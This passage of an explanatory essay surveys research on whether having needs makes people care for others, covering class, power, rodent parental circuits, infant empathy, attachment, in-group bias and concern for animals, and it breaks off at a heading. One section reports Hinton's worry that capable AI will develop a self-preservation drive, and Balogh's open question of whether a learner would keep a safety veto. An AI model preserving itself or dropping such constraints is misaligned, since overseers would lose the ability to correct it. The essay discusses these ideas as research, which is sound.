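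The experiment covers one favour in one city. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* also found that people returned more letters in better-off suburbs, but return rates were linked to residents' education and jobs, and not consistently to their economic resources. Money may therefore not be the reason people in richer areas return more letters.

### Helping more without caring more

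Suppose Maria and Claire care equally about the people around them. Maria can't afford childcare, so she and her neighbour take turns looking after each other's children. Claire pays a nursery. A researcher who counted hours spent helping neighbours would conclude that Maria was kinder. Then a charity collector asks each of them for $20, which is a day's food for Maria's family but very little to Claire. Claire gives and Maria doesn't, so a researcher who counted donations would conclude that Claire was kinder.

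In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) argue that both things happen. They reanalysed 245 of the studies in Wu's meta-analysis, keeping only those with objective measures of class and actual behaviour. The correlation between class and helping was 0.10 when people helped without meeting the recipient, as with a donation, and 0.03 when they dealt with the recipient directly. The small negative correlation in Wu's data for helping acquaintances, including neighbours and colleagues, is consistent with this, but it is only just statistically significant.

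One proposed explanation is that working-class people see themselves as more connected to others because they have had to rely on them. The evidence for this is thinner. In a German survey, lower-class people felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt that way spent more time looking after someone in need of care, but both associations were tiny. People who can't afford a professional carer also have to do the caring themselves, which could explain the extra time.

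Stark and colleagues then ran an experiment with 958 people online. Each received either $0.50 or $2 and could share it with a partner who had nothing. For half of them, the partner could reject the offer, in which case neither got a bonus. Those with $2 shared an average of 80 cents when the partner could reject the offer and 55 cents when the partner couldn't.

Depending on someone made people hand over more money, and the researchers take this as evidence that dependence makes people more prosocial. But a completely selfish player would also offer more to a partner who could punish a low offer. The experiment therefore clearly shows how dependence can produce generous behaviour, but not whether it produces concern.

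As with charity figures, the result also depends on whether giving is measured in money or as a share of what people had. People with $2 shared 68 cents on average and people with $0.50 shared 20 cents, so the richer players gave over three times as much money. But they gave 34% of what they had, and the poorer players gave 40%.

Giving time can also cost the rich more, since a surgeon loses more pay than a cleaner by taking an hour off work. This might explain why *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (Ellwood, 2022) found that higher-status people were more generous with money but less generous with time. But higher-class people volunteered more in Korndörfer's surveys, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

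### Power over other people

All of this concerns class. Power has a separate body of research, and the failed replications of Piff's work don't count against it.

In a 2008 study by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues, people met in pairs and told each other about experiences that had caused them suffering. Those who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion while listening. Heart measurements suggested that they also regulated their emotions more. They could tell what the speaker was feeling about as well as the others could, but they seemed less interested in forming a relationship with the speaker.

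The researchers measured people's sense of power but didn't change it, so perhaps being cool and detached leads people to feel powerful. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) tried to change it. They had some participants write about a time when they had power over someone, others about a time when someone had power over them, and a third group about something neutral. Everyone then watched a hand squeeze a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls hand movements.

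Watching someone move usually makes the viewer's motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, more excitable, as if the viewer were getting ready to make the same movement. Researchers call this motor resonance, and they can measure it by applying a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex and recording how strongly the viewer's hand muscles respond. People who had written about having power showed less motor resonance than people who had written about lacking power.

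A weaker response to a hand squeezing a ball is very different from not caring about the person squeezing it. Writing about power for a few minutes doesn't give anyone power, and it may change people's mood or how hard they concentrate. The difference could also come mainly from the people who wrote about being powerless. An employee has good reason to pay close attention to a boss who can sack her, but she can become very good at reading him without wishing him well.

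### Does security erode concern?

Very little evidence still supports the idea that wealth reduces concern for others. The early studies were small, their direct replications failed, and richer people are slightly more prosocial in the pooled data. Wealth could still reduce concern a little if rich people's greater ability to afford giving hides the effect. But the effect should then show up in compassion, or in favours that are about equally easy for everyone. Large samples found little difference in compassion, and rich households returned far more of Joost's transfer cards.

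How power affects care is a more open question. Van Kleef's study measured compassion itself, so it is more relevant than most of the class research, but it found only a correlation. Hogeveen's experiment measured something much less closely related to care.

Rich people still have needs, and they may not feel much more independent than poor people. In Stark's German data, the correlation between class and feeling dependent on things outside one's control was only −0.05. So comparing rich and poor people can't test whether care requires needs, but it makes it hard to believe that having more unmet needs, within the range found in ordinary life, makes people care much more.

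## Infants and the people who care for them

A newborn can't feed itself or get away from danger. It has more urgent needs than almost any adult, but other people have to meet them. The main rival to the idea that care grows out of one's own needs is that mammals evolved a system for looking after their helpless young, and that in humans this system came to respond to friends and sometimes strangers too.

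If that is right, an agent cares because something in it responds to another's need. Its own hunger or fear could even interfere with that response.

### From pups to strangers

In 2013 the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed that human altruism grew out of the way mammals retrieve their young. When a rat pup ends up outside the nest, its mother carries it back in her mouth. Preston argued that a similar urge can send someone into an icy river after a drowning stranger. If so, people should feel the urge most strongly when they know how to help and the victim is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need. They should feel it more for a drowning toddler, for example, than for a middle-aged man with long-term debts.

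*Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* outlines the biology behind the model. Animals that have never had young tend to avoid newborns, but they approach them after giving birth or getting used to pups. Retrieving pups depends on the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. The wider circuit includes the amygdala and reward regions such as the nucleus accumbens, and it involves dopamine, oxytocin and the hormones of pregnancy. Animals that aren't parents can also come to retrieve unrelated pups, so the system can respond to more than an animal's own offspring.

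The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces caring for others back to self-care. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), she names caring as one of four brain processes behind morality, along with others such as learning local customs and recognising what others feel. In her *2016 AAAS Induction* (2020), she explains that evolution modified the mechanisms for self-survival so that "me" grew to include "me-and-mine". A rat that looks after her own food and safety also looks after her pups', and she feels pain when separated from them. With related genetic changes, this care extended to mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers. Oxytocin is central to this account, though it works with other hormones. *What neuroscience tells us about morality*, in The Montreal Review, adds that care for people outside the family may be less intense.

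Needs matter in Churchland's version, because without self-care evolution would have had nothing to modify. But needs alone weren't enough to produce the modification. A sea turtle gets hungry and flees from sharks, yet she buries her eggs and leaves. In mammals, evolution added something that looks a lot like homeostatic coupling, since the mother feels bad when her young are in trouble.

### Why a mouse looks after pups

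The best evidence for a caregiving system comes from rodents, because researchers can change an animal's hormones or brain cells and see what it does. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews this work. Female rats with damage to the medial preoptic area stopped retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, though they could still move and perceive normally. Activating one group of cells there made male mice less aggressive and made both sexes groom pups. Other cells promote attacks on pups, and the two kinds inhibit each other, so the same mouse can switch between care and attack.

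During pregnancy, oestradiol and progesterone make the preoptic cells respond more selectively to pups. Mice whose preoptic area lacks receptors for another hormone, prolactin, still produce milk but don't care for their young. Oxytocin seems to matter mainly at the start of caregiving. Mice without it take longer to begin, but then have only subtle problems. Mothers also come to find pups highly rewarding. Mother rats will press a lever to reach them, in some cases more often than for cocaine.

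Hunger can reduce care for infants, which is the opposite of what we would expect if needs led to care. Going without food can make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, because the brain cells that drive hunger inhibit the preoptic area, a region involved in parental care. Researchers can produce the same behaviour by switching on those cells directly. But hungry females that were already used to pups didn't attack them.

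That experience can also lead animals to start caring for pups. Virgin females that had ignored or avoided pups start to retrieve and lick them after repeated exposure, even if researchers have removed their ovaries. Male mice often kill pups, but *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* notes that they stop and begin caring for pups around the time their own are due.

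Some mice will cross water, which mice dislike, to rescue pups that aren't theirs. In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) put pups on the far side of a small pool that was empty, 3 mm deep or 20 mm deep. They tested ten mothers and ten virgins who had lived with the mothers, and the virgins did better than the mothers in the deepest water.

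The virgins didn't necessarily care more. They also entered the pool faster when there were no pups, so the mothers may have been warier of water. Every mouse also went through the three depths in the same order, which gave the virgins time to practise. But the virgins still got wet for unrelated pups, as we would expect from Preston's model.

Results from a mouse in 20 mm of water may not apply to a human rescuer. In human mothers, signals from infants activate some of the same reward regions, often more strongly when the infant is their own. But those regions respond to many pleasant things, so the overlap is weak evidence that a parental system leads people to help strangers.

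Parental care can also involve aggression. Nursing mice attack unfamiliar adults to protect their litters, and oxytocin contributes to the attacks. If human concern grew out of parental care, we should expect it to favor some people over others and sometimes be dangerous to outsiders.

### Concern in the first two years

Psychologists used to think that a baby who hears another baby cry is upset only for itself. They thought concern for others appeared in the second year, when children can better tell their own feelings from other people's. In 2013 Maayan Davidov, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues argued that it starts earlier. In one study they drew on, mothers pretended to hurt themselves in front of babies between 8 and 16 months old. Even the youngest often looked concerned or seemed to be trying to work out what had happened, and few became distressed themselves.

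Davidov's group reported in 2021 that babies showed signs of concern at three months. Those who showed more concern at that age also tended to help more at 18 months. A three-month-old can't help anyone or describe a feeling, so the evidence is a facial expression or sound that an adult has scored as concern. The baby might be showing something closer to interest. The link with later helping makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a generally alert and sociable baby might score high on both measures.

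Helping becomes common later, during the second year. In a 1992 study, Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and colleagues trained the mothers of 27 toddlers to record what their children did when someone was upset. Soon after their first birthdays, the children seldom tried to help. By the age of two, most of them did, for example by hugging the person or fetching something. Their help didn't always suit the person, as when a toddler offers his own teddy bear to a crying adult.

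Children show concern so early that they can't need much experience of hardship to develop it. But all the babies studied had needs, and nearly all had someone looking after them, so we can't tell from these studies which of the two mattered.

Twin studies help to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes on which people differ. Researchers can therefore make a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences:

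heritability = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008) watched 409 pairs of twins react as their mother or a researcher pretended to be in pain. Between 14 and 36 months, genes explained more and more of the differences in empathy, and the home the twins shared explained less. Heritability, the share of such differences that genes explain, can be estimated by doubling the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores for concern correlated at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.30, this would give a heritability of 0.30. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Abramson and colleagues estimated heritability at about 48% for affective empathy and 27% for cognitive empathy.

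These figures count against the view that caring parents produce caring children. If they did, twins who grow up together should resemble each other for reasons other than their genes, and that resemblance should last. But parenting could still matter without producing this resemblance, because parents may treat twins differently and a child's genes can affect how much affection the child receives. Families that volunteer for twin studies also rarely include severely neglected children. If most homes provide enough care, the differences between them might matter little, even though a complete lack of care could do great harm.

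### Feeling safe enough to help

In attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed, a child with a secure attachment expects comfort when she is frightened. Bowlby thought people also have a caregiving system. *Attachment Security, Compassion, and Altruism* (2005) argues that insecurity inhibits this system, because someone preoccupied with her own safety has less attention for another person's distress.

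This suggests that making people feel safer should make them more compassionate. Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 with five experiments in both Israel and the United States (*Attachment, caregiving, and altruism*). In some of them, participants watched a young woman perform a series of increasingly unpleasant tasks. When she couldn't bring herself to touch a tarantula, they could take her place.

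The researchers had first reminded some participants of a person who made them feel secure, either by flashing that person's name too briefly to notice or by asking them to recall being with that person. Others thought of someone they knew but didn't rely on. Those reminded of a source of security felt more compassion and were more willing to take over. According to Addiss and colleagues, security increased compassion and altruistic behaviour in all five experiments. Participants with more attachment anxiety, meaning a fear of rejection, felt more personal distress but were no more likely to help.

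A reminder of a loving person might also make people more caring by prompting them to think about kindness. The researchers tested whether better mood explained the effect and rejected that explanation. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many experiments that use brief or hidden reminders, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, it is important that people became more caring when they felt less vulnerable.

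Outside the laboratory, securely attached people also tend to be more caring. The review *From Oxytocin to Compassion* reports that early security predicts more compassion later, including towards strangers. A 2022 meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues found more empathy among securely attached children and adolescents. These are correlations, and an easygoing child may find it easier both to trust her parents and to feel for others.

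In a 2024 paper, Stern and colleagues traced the link across three generations. They observed 184 American 13-year-olds asking their mothers for help with a problem, then watched the teenagers with close friends every year until they were 19. Those whose mothers had been more empathic gave their friends more empathic support. Among the teenagers who later had children, those who had supported their friends more were more supportive parents, and their children showed more empathy. But genes that mothers passed on could explain some of the similarity between generations, and the finding about the children's empathy relied on their parents' reports.

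Researchers can separate the effects of genes and upbringing more cleanly in voles by having other parents raise the pups. A prairie vole's treatment of unfamiliar pups depended mainly on who had reared it, not on who its genetic parents were, according to *Intergenerational transmission of alloparental behavior and oxytocin and vasopressin receptor distribution*. Males whose foster mothers had given more active care retrieved pups more, but females raised by such mothers licked pups less.

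### Children in Romanian institutions

When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions, many since soon after birth. Staff worked in shifts and looked after many children at once, so a crying baby often got no response. These children had the same needs as other infants, but more of those needs went unmet.

Some of the children from the institutions were adopted by families in Britain, and researchers followed them into adulthood. Those who had spent more than six months in the institutions were more likely to have lasting social problems, such as being overfriendly with strangers. But adoptive parents may have chosen the healthiest children, and those who left early may have differed in other ways from those who left late.

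The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to care at random. It recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions, placed half with foster families it trained and paid, and left the rest in the usual care. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time. The researchers didn't stop anyone from leaving an institution later, and they kept comparing the children by their original groups. Many in the comparison group eventually moved to families too, so the results probably understate how much foster care helped.

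At age three and a half, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of those left in usual care. At eight, teachers rated the social skills of children fostered before 20 months about as highly as those of children who had never lived in an institution. Children fostered later did no better than those left in usual care. The researchers hadn't assigned the age of placement at random, so the 20-month cut-off is less certain than the benefit of foster care.

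Attachment and social skills are not the same as concern for others, and a child can be charming without caring about anybody. Humphreys and colleagues came closest to measuring concern in 2015, when they assessed the children's callous-unemotional traits at about age 12. Boys who had gone to foster care had fewer of these traits than boys left in the usual care, but girls showed no such difference. Among the boys, the benefit seemed to come from how caregivers responded to a child's distress rather than from their general warmth.

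That is the most direct evidence that being cared for makes people less callous, though it comes from one sex in one modest sample. Foster care also improved the children's intelligence and language, which could have affected how they dealt with other people. Genes contribute to callous traits too, so care is only part of the explanation.

The Romanian results still make it hard to argue that need is enough to produce normal social development. They suggest instead that need gives a baby chances to learn from how people respond. When a hungry baby cries and someone comes, the baby learns something about what people do when someone is upset. If nobody comes, the baby has the same need but doesn't learn this. The link between emotional neglect and lower empathy fits this explanation.

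A helpless infant's need may matter because someone responds to it. This is a version of the contributing reading that specifies the other condition in advance, namely a responsive caregiver. It would give little support to building a robot that needs power and plugs itself into the wall, because nobody has to look after that robot.

### Geoffrey Hinton's artificial mothers

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks a superintelligent AI with these instincts would look after humans and would usually not want to remove the instincts.

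Man and Damasio want to give machines a drive to preserve themselves. Hinton expects clever AI to develop one anyway and considers that drive dangerous. He wants the machine to "care about us more than it cares about itself" (November 2025, quoted in Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*).

Hinton has said he doesn't know how to build maternal care into a machine, according to Entrepreneur. He told Zhao (2025) that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. But a machine with only that kind of personal distress could relieve its own distress without helping the baby.

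The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers don't have, TechCentral.ie reports. He argues that computers could at best simulate this care, and might stop if their incentives changed. The rodent research partly supports him, since hormones do a great deal to make mothers care, but it doesn't show that only hormones could do so. In mice, hormones change which cells respond to pups and how strongly. Engineers might be able to give a human's needs similar priority in a computer by other means.

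Balogh tried this in a tiny simulated world where people ask for water. A "mother" network first teaches a "child" network which actions are acceptable. The child can then pursue its own rewards, but whenever an acceptable action is available, a veto blocks the unacceptable ones, however large their reward. Balogh also proved that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, it will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm, so concern has to come from something other than the learner's own reward. The veto supplies that concern only while the veto stays in place, and Balogh has no general proof that the child would choose to keep it.

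## Rival football fans and other divided groups

Mothers favour their own young, and adults are also selective about whom they care for. A football fan gets as hungry as a fan of a rival club, and an electric shock hurts them both. If sharing the same needs were enough to make people care about each other, it wouldn't matter which club either fan supported.

### Taking a shock for a rival

In 2010 Grit Hein, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned male football fans in Switzerland while two other men received painful shocks to the hand. One apparently supported the participant's team and the other a rival team. The participants also received shocks, so they knew how much the shocks hurt. Later they could reduce another man's pain by taking half of it themselves, or they could refuse and watch either a football video or the man suffering.

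Participants helped fellow fans more often than rivals. The front of the left insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain, and according to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, participants with a stronger response were more willing to share a fellow fan's pain than a rival's. The ventral striatum was more active when a rival was in pain, and participants with more activity there tended to think worse of the rival and help him less.

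The study was small, and the ventral striatum responds to many things besides pleasure, so the result doesn't establish that they enjoyed seeing him hurt.

People make sacrifices for strangers when no rivalry divides them. In *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping* (Hein, Lamm and colleagues, 2011), 20 women could take all of a stranger's shock themselves, watch her receive it, or watch a video of landscapes instead. They took the shock on 54% of the painful trials. Women who had sweated more when they saw the stranger in pain helped more (r = 0.51), and so did women whose reactions to her pain and their own were closer in strength. Knowing how strongly a woman reacted to her own pain didn't improve the prediction of how much she would help. This is weak evidence against the contributing reading, which predicts that people who feel their own needs more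 strongly will care more about others.

### Needles and violet hands

Xu and colleagues at Peking University found a similar pattern with race in 2009. They showed Chinese and white students videos in which a needle pricked someone's face or a cotton bud touched it. The students' cingulate cortex responded less to pain in faces of the other race, though they rated the pain about the same for both races. Han notes in *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy* that the bias is evident in several ethnic groups.

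In *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain*, Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010) used magnetic pulses to measure a different response. When people see a needle enter a hand, the matching muscle in their own hand usually becomes harder to activate, as if they were in pain themselves. Black and white participants both responded this way to hands of their own race but not to hands of the other. The response to the other race was weaker in people with more implicit racial bias, which shows up in quick associations rather than stated beliefs.

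The participants' muscles also responded to violet hands. These look stranger than any human hand, so unfamiliar skin alone can't explain the missing response to hands of another race. In later brain scans, however, the insula responded less to both violet hands and hands of another race, so unfamiliarity may affect some responses to pain and not others.

*Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* tested whether people react to race only because it usually marks who is on their side. Participants were put on arbitrary teams that each had Chinese and white members. They felt more similar to their own teammates, but their brains still responded more to the pain of people of their own race, and the teams made no significant difference. But Shen, Hu and colleagues found in *Racial bias in neural response for pain is modulated by minimal group* that arbitrary groups did change the effect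 of race.

In *(Not) part of the team*, an experiment with about 60 South Africans, people placed on an arbitrary team, the Eagles, said they felt much sorrier for an injured teammate than for an injured member of the other team, the Leopards. Race also affected their answers.

### How large is the gap?

*Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* pooled its own four studies of how much concern people felt for political allies and opponents. People felt more concern for allies, and the difference was large (r = 0.44). If equal numbers saw an ally and an opponent, the average person who saw an ally felt more concern than about 84% of those who saw an opponent. The gap was wider among liberals (r = 0.52) than among conservatives (r = 0.36). But one team ran all four studies, which covered only one kind of division and relied on what people reported feeling, so the figure shouldn't be used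 as an estimate of group bias in general.

Pooling brain scans can't give a better figure for the size of the difference, because the usual method only shows where in the brain results from different studies overlap. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025) combined 19 studies and found that the bias involved the left front insula and the medial prefrontal cortex, an area people use to think about others' minds. An earlier analysis, *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, found a stronger response to the in-group in the medial prefrontal cortex but not in the insula. The insula's role therefore looks less certain than Hein's football study suggests.

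In *Intergroup Empathy*, a doctoral thesis from Belgrade, Čolić (2023) reviewed the research and found that brain studies always reported a bias, but studies of what people said or did often didn't. Researchers rarely discussed this difference, and those who did attributed it to people hiding their prejudices. Čolić therefore ran four experiments with football fans, who have little reason to hide their dislike of a rival.

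The fans showed no bias when they judged pain without any context or when a rival had an everyday mishap, but they did when the injury came from foul play in a match. How strongly they identified with their team and how threatened they felt also affected the bias.

This doesn't contradict Hein's result, since taking a shock requires a sacrifice that rating pain doesn't. But it suggests that group membership limits concern mainly when the situation makes people think about their groups.

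### Pleasure at a rival's pain

People sometimes feel schadenfreude, or pleasure at another's misfortune, when members of an out-group suffer. This is a greater problem for the claim that needs lead to care than indifference would be. *Us and them* (Cikara, Bruneau and Saxe, 2011) treats schadenfreude as an alternative to empathy when groups compete.

People can feel less empathy for rivals even when the rivalry is new. In *Their pain gives us pleasure* (2014), Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues put people on new teams and set the teams against each other. The participants then read about good and bad events, unrelated to the contest, that had happened to members of each team. They felt less sorry about a rival's bad luck than a teammate's and took more pleasure in it. They were also more annoyed by a rival's good luck. Almost 500 people took part in the series of experiments, according to Behavioral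 Scientist's *Schadenfreude in Gaza*.

Participants in one experiment also read about people on neither team. They felt similarly about teammates and these outsiders, but differently about rivals. The gap therefore came mostly from antipathy towards rivals rather than unusual warmth towards teammates. It remained when the researchers announced that the rivals had fallen behind or were no longer a threat. It shrank when the researchers made the two teams look less like tight, unified groups.

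Rivalries between real fans last longer than those between laboratory teams, and they can lead to violence. In a 2011 study of devoted Red Sox and Yankees fans, Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske found that the ventral striatum, a brain region associated with reward, responded when the rival baseball team failed, even when it was playing a third team. Fans with a stronger response said they were more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a rival fan. The study didn't measure whether they did so, but the result suggests that pleasure at a rival's failure can go along with a willingness to cause harm.

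*Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (Bruneau, 2017) surveyed Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. The gap between people's empathy for their own group and their empathy for the other group predicted their attitudes to helping and harm better than their general empathic concern did.

People who felt more empathy for the out-group were more willing to help it and less willing to let it come to harm, while those who felt more empathy for their own group showed the opposite pattern. If the relation is causal, a Hungarian who came to feel more empathy for other Hungarians could become less willing to help refugees. We can't tell from the surveys whether it is causal, because people who already disliked the out-group may have played down their sympathy for it. But the Turkish veterans who had seen combat also gave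 more to a Turkish family and less to a Kurdish one.

### When a stranger from the other group helps

Group boundaries can change quickly. In Hein, Engelmann and colleagues' *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (2016), 40 Swiss men watched a Swiss man and a man of Balkan descent receive painful shocks. The participants had a worse impression of people of Balkan descent, a large minority in Switzerland, and their left insula responded less to the Balkan man's pain than to the Swiss man's.

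Next, each participant expected to receive 20 shocks himself. Before each one, another man could give up five Swiss francs to cancel it, and he did so 15 times. Half the participants believed this helper was Balkan, and the other half believed he was Swiss. Finally, all the participants watched two new men, again one Swiss and one Balkan, receive shocks.

Participants with a Balkan helper now responded more to the new Balkan man's pain. Participants with a Swiss helper showed no such change.

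The researchers explained this with a standard model of learning from surprise:

δ = α(λ − V)

V is how good an outcome the participant expects, λ is how good it turns out to be, and α is the learning rate, which the researchers set at 0.3. The result, δ, is the prediction error, or how much the participant learns from the surprise. The researchers gave help a value of 54 and used each participant's first impression of the helper's group as his starting V. Suppose a participant rates Balkan men at 24 and Swiss men at 36. The first act of help then produces a prediction error of 0.3 × (54 − 24) = 9 if the helper is Balkan and 5.4 if the helper is Swiss.

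Men whose insula tracked these errors more strongly later showed a larger change in their response to Balkan people's pain. The first two acts of help predicted the change, and later ones added little. The exact number isn't very reliable because the group had only 20 men.

Both groups expected the same shocks and escaped the same number, so their own vulnerability can't explain why only one group changed. The difference came from who helped them. Their vulnerability did give the helper something to relieve, as a baby's hunger gives a parent a reason to come.

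The experiment measured the men's brain responses but didn't test whether they would help a Balkan stranger in return. A stronger insula response may partly reflect attention, and we don't know how long the change lasted.

People can also learn empathy by watching others. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, people's empathy rose or fell after they saw how strongly others reacted to someone's pain. Living among an out-group may have a larger effect. *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases in empathy* (Ellwood, 2022) describes a study of white students who had spent a long time in China. Their brains responded more to pain in Asian faces than in white ones. However, people who choose to move to China may have been more open to begin with. Even if living there caused the difference,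 it would only have changed which group they favoured.

Deliberate attempts to widen empathy have had less consistent results. *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality by cultivating the belief that empathy is unlimited* (2022) used a performance to persuade people that they wouldn't run out of empathy. Afterwards, 86% chose to hug an out-group member rather than just shake hands, compared with 70% of a control group. But *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) tested online attempts to change the same belief and found that they could lower people's empathy but not raise it.

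### Rats that free strangers

Researchers can control whom a rat has lived with from birth, which they can't do with football fans. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats learn to open a narrow tube to free a trapped cagemate. In 2014 they varied which rat was trapped. White rats freed white strangers but generally not strangers from an unfamiliar black-and-white strain. White rats that had shared a cage with one black-and-white rat for two weeks freed strangers of that strain too.

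The researchers also moved newborn white rats into black-and-white litters, so that they grew up without seeing another white rat. As adults, these rats freed black-and-white strangers from the tube but not white strangers, whose bodies and needs were just like their own.

Rats may open the door because they want company, as Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014. If so, these results show whom rats like to be with rather than whom they care about. Distress also seems to play a part. In a 2016 experiment by Ben-Ami Bartal's group, rats given an anti-anxiety drug mostly stopped freeing trapped rats but still opened the tube for chocolate. Rats may therefore open the door to end their own discomfort at the other rat's distress.

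An unconscious animal doesn't show distress. In 2025 two California laboratories, led by Li Zhang and Weizhe Hong, reported that mice sniff and groom a companion they find under anaesthetic. In Zhang's experiments the mice then bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue, which helped to open its airway. The unconscious mice recovered sooner when another mouse tended them.

A mouse can do what looks like first aid without understanding that its companion is in danger. It may just keep prodding a mouse that doesn't react. But the mice in Zhang's study made more effort for a familiar companion than for a stranger, though both were equally helpless.

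### Do people fail to notice?

Someone defending the claim could reply that people care about those who share their vulnerability but often overlook that vulnerability in members of an out-group. On this view, a fan would care about his rival if he fully recognized that the rival could suffer as he does.

This is probably true in some cases, because people see pain less readily in Black faces than in white ones, and nobody can respond to pain they haven't seen. In *We cannot empathize with what we do not recognize*, 125 white South Africans rated how much concern they felt for Black and white people in different situations. When the harm to the Black person came from structural racism, meaning disadvantages built into society, they felt less concern for the Black person than for the white one (2.9 against 5.2). When it came from one person's racist behaviour, they felt much more for the Black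 person (5.2 against 1.6). The harm was easier to recognise in the second case, but it is also easier to feel sorry for the victim of a particular bully, and the situations differed in other ways.

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015), in *Minding the Gap*, found that short descriptions of individuals also reduced the empathy gap between competing teams, particularly when they described what the person was thinking and feeling. They also found that the descriptions worked by making people less likely to register which team the person belonged to. This makes the study weaker evidence for the reply, because participants may just have lost track of who the rivals were instead of seeing their humanity more clearly.

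Schadenfreude is much harder to explain this way, because nobody can enjoy a rival's pain without noticing it. The football fans in Hein's study had felt the same shocks, and they still helped rivals less. People may also feel less concern for political opponents because they think those opponents behave badly. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* gives this explanation for the wider gap among liberals.

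A defender could answer that these people notice the pain but don't treat it as being like their own. That may be true, but then whose pain they care about depends on something other than shared vulnerability.

### Competition, familiarity and similarity

Competition best explains hostility. In Cikara's experiments, it turned strangers into rivals within an hour, and the fans in Čolić's study showed bias when the injury happened in a match. But competition can't explain every gap in empathy, because white and Chinese students weren't competing when they watched needles prick faces. Telling people that the contest was effectively over also didn't remove their bias.

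Familiarity better explains the results for the rats, the mice and perhaps the students in China. It can't explain football rivalries, in which fans may live in the same city and know each other well. Living side by side also didn't protect trust in Tajik villages after the civil war. Familiarity may make someone seem safe or normal, but it doesn't help much if people know each other by the side they fought on.

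Similarity is the weakest of the three, though the claim about shared needs relies on it most. Two rival football fans of the same age and sex, with the same language and hobby, are about as similar as strangers can be. Batson's participants did feel more for Elaine when her answers matched their own, but those answers were about her values and interests, not her body. White rats that grew up among black-and-white rats helped that strain and not their own.

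## Human concern for other animals

If shared vulnerability leads to care, we would expect people to care about other animals, which also have to regulate their bodies and, in many cases, feel pain. A pig, for example, needs food, water and warmth, and squeals when something hurts it.

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, according to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about ten animals for every person alive. This figure excludes fish, and estimates of the number caught in the wild reach a trillion or more a year.

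People may still feel for animals despite these numbers. A man can eat chicken every day because it is cheap and still be upset by a slaughterhouse video. Researchers have asked people to choose between species to find out which animals they feel for, and how much.

### From chimpanzees to oak trees

*Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) used photographs of 52 species: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. About 3,500 people took part online, and the researchers analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults.

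Each person saw 22 pairs of photographs, with no information about the species. Some people chose the organism in each pair whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better. The others chose the one they would save first if both were in danger of death. A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it.

The researchers compared these scores with how long ago each species' ancestors split from ours, about 7 million years ago for chimpanzees and 1.5 billion for plants. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. They were steeply lower for species with earlier splits, levelling off at about 611 million years. Compassion scores fell more slowly and levelled off at about 565 million years. Species that scored high on one usually scored high on the other (r = 0.87).

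The point at which empathy levels off is uncertain and could plausibly lie anywhere from 518 to 703 million years of evolutionary divergence from humans. People empathized with scallops about as little as with plants and fungi, although scallops are much closer relatives of ours. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to empathize with anything that has no visible head or front end.

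Some species didn't fit the curve for compassion. People were much less willing to save a tick than other invertebrates, perhaps because ticks are parasites, but they were unusually willing to save a great white shark, even though it can be dangerous. They also favoured the oak over other plants, and it scored higher than the tick. An oak can dry out or rot, but as far as anyone knows it feels nothing.

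Asking people to choose between two species shows only how they rank species. Someone who loved all animals and someone who barely cared about any could rank them the same way. The sample was also entirely European, and hunters or herders might answer differently.

Similarity seems to matter a great deal across species, though it explained little about rival fans. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, argues that people respond to faces, eyes, voices and movements that resemble their own. This kind of similarity differs from having the same needs. A trout needs food and oxygen as much as a chimpanzee does, but its face doesn't move in ways that people can read.

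### A chimpanzee with a human's mind

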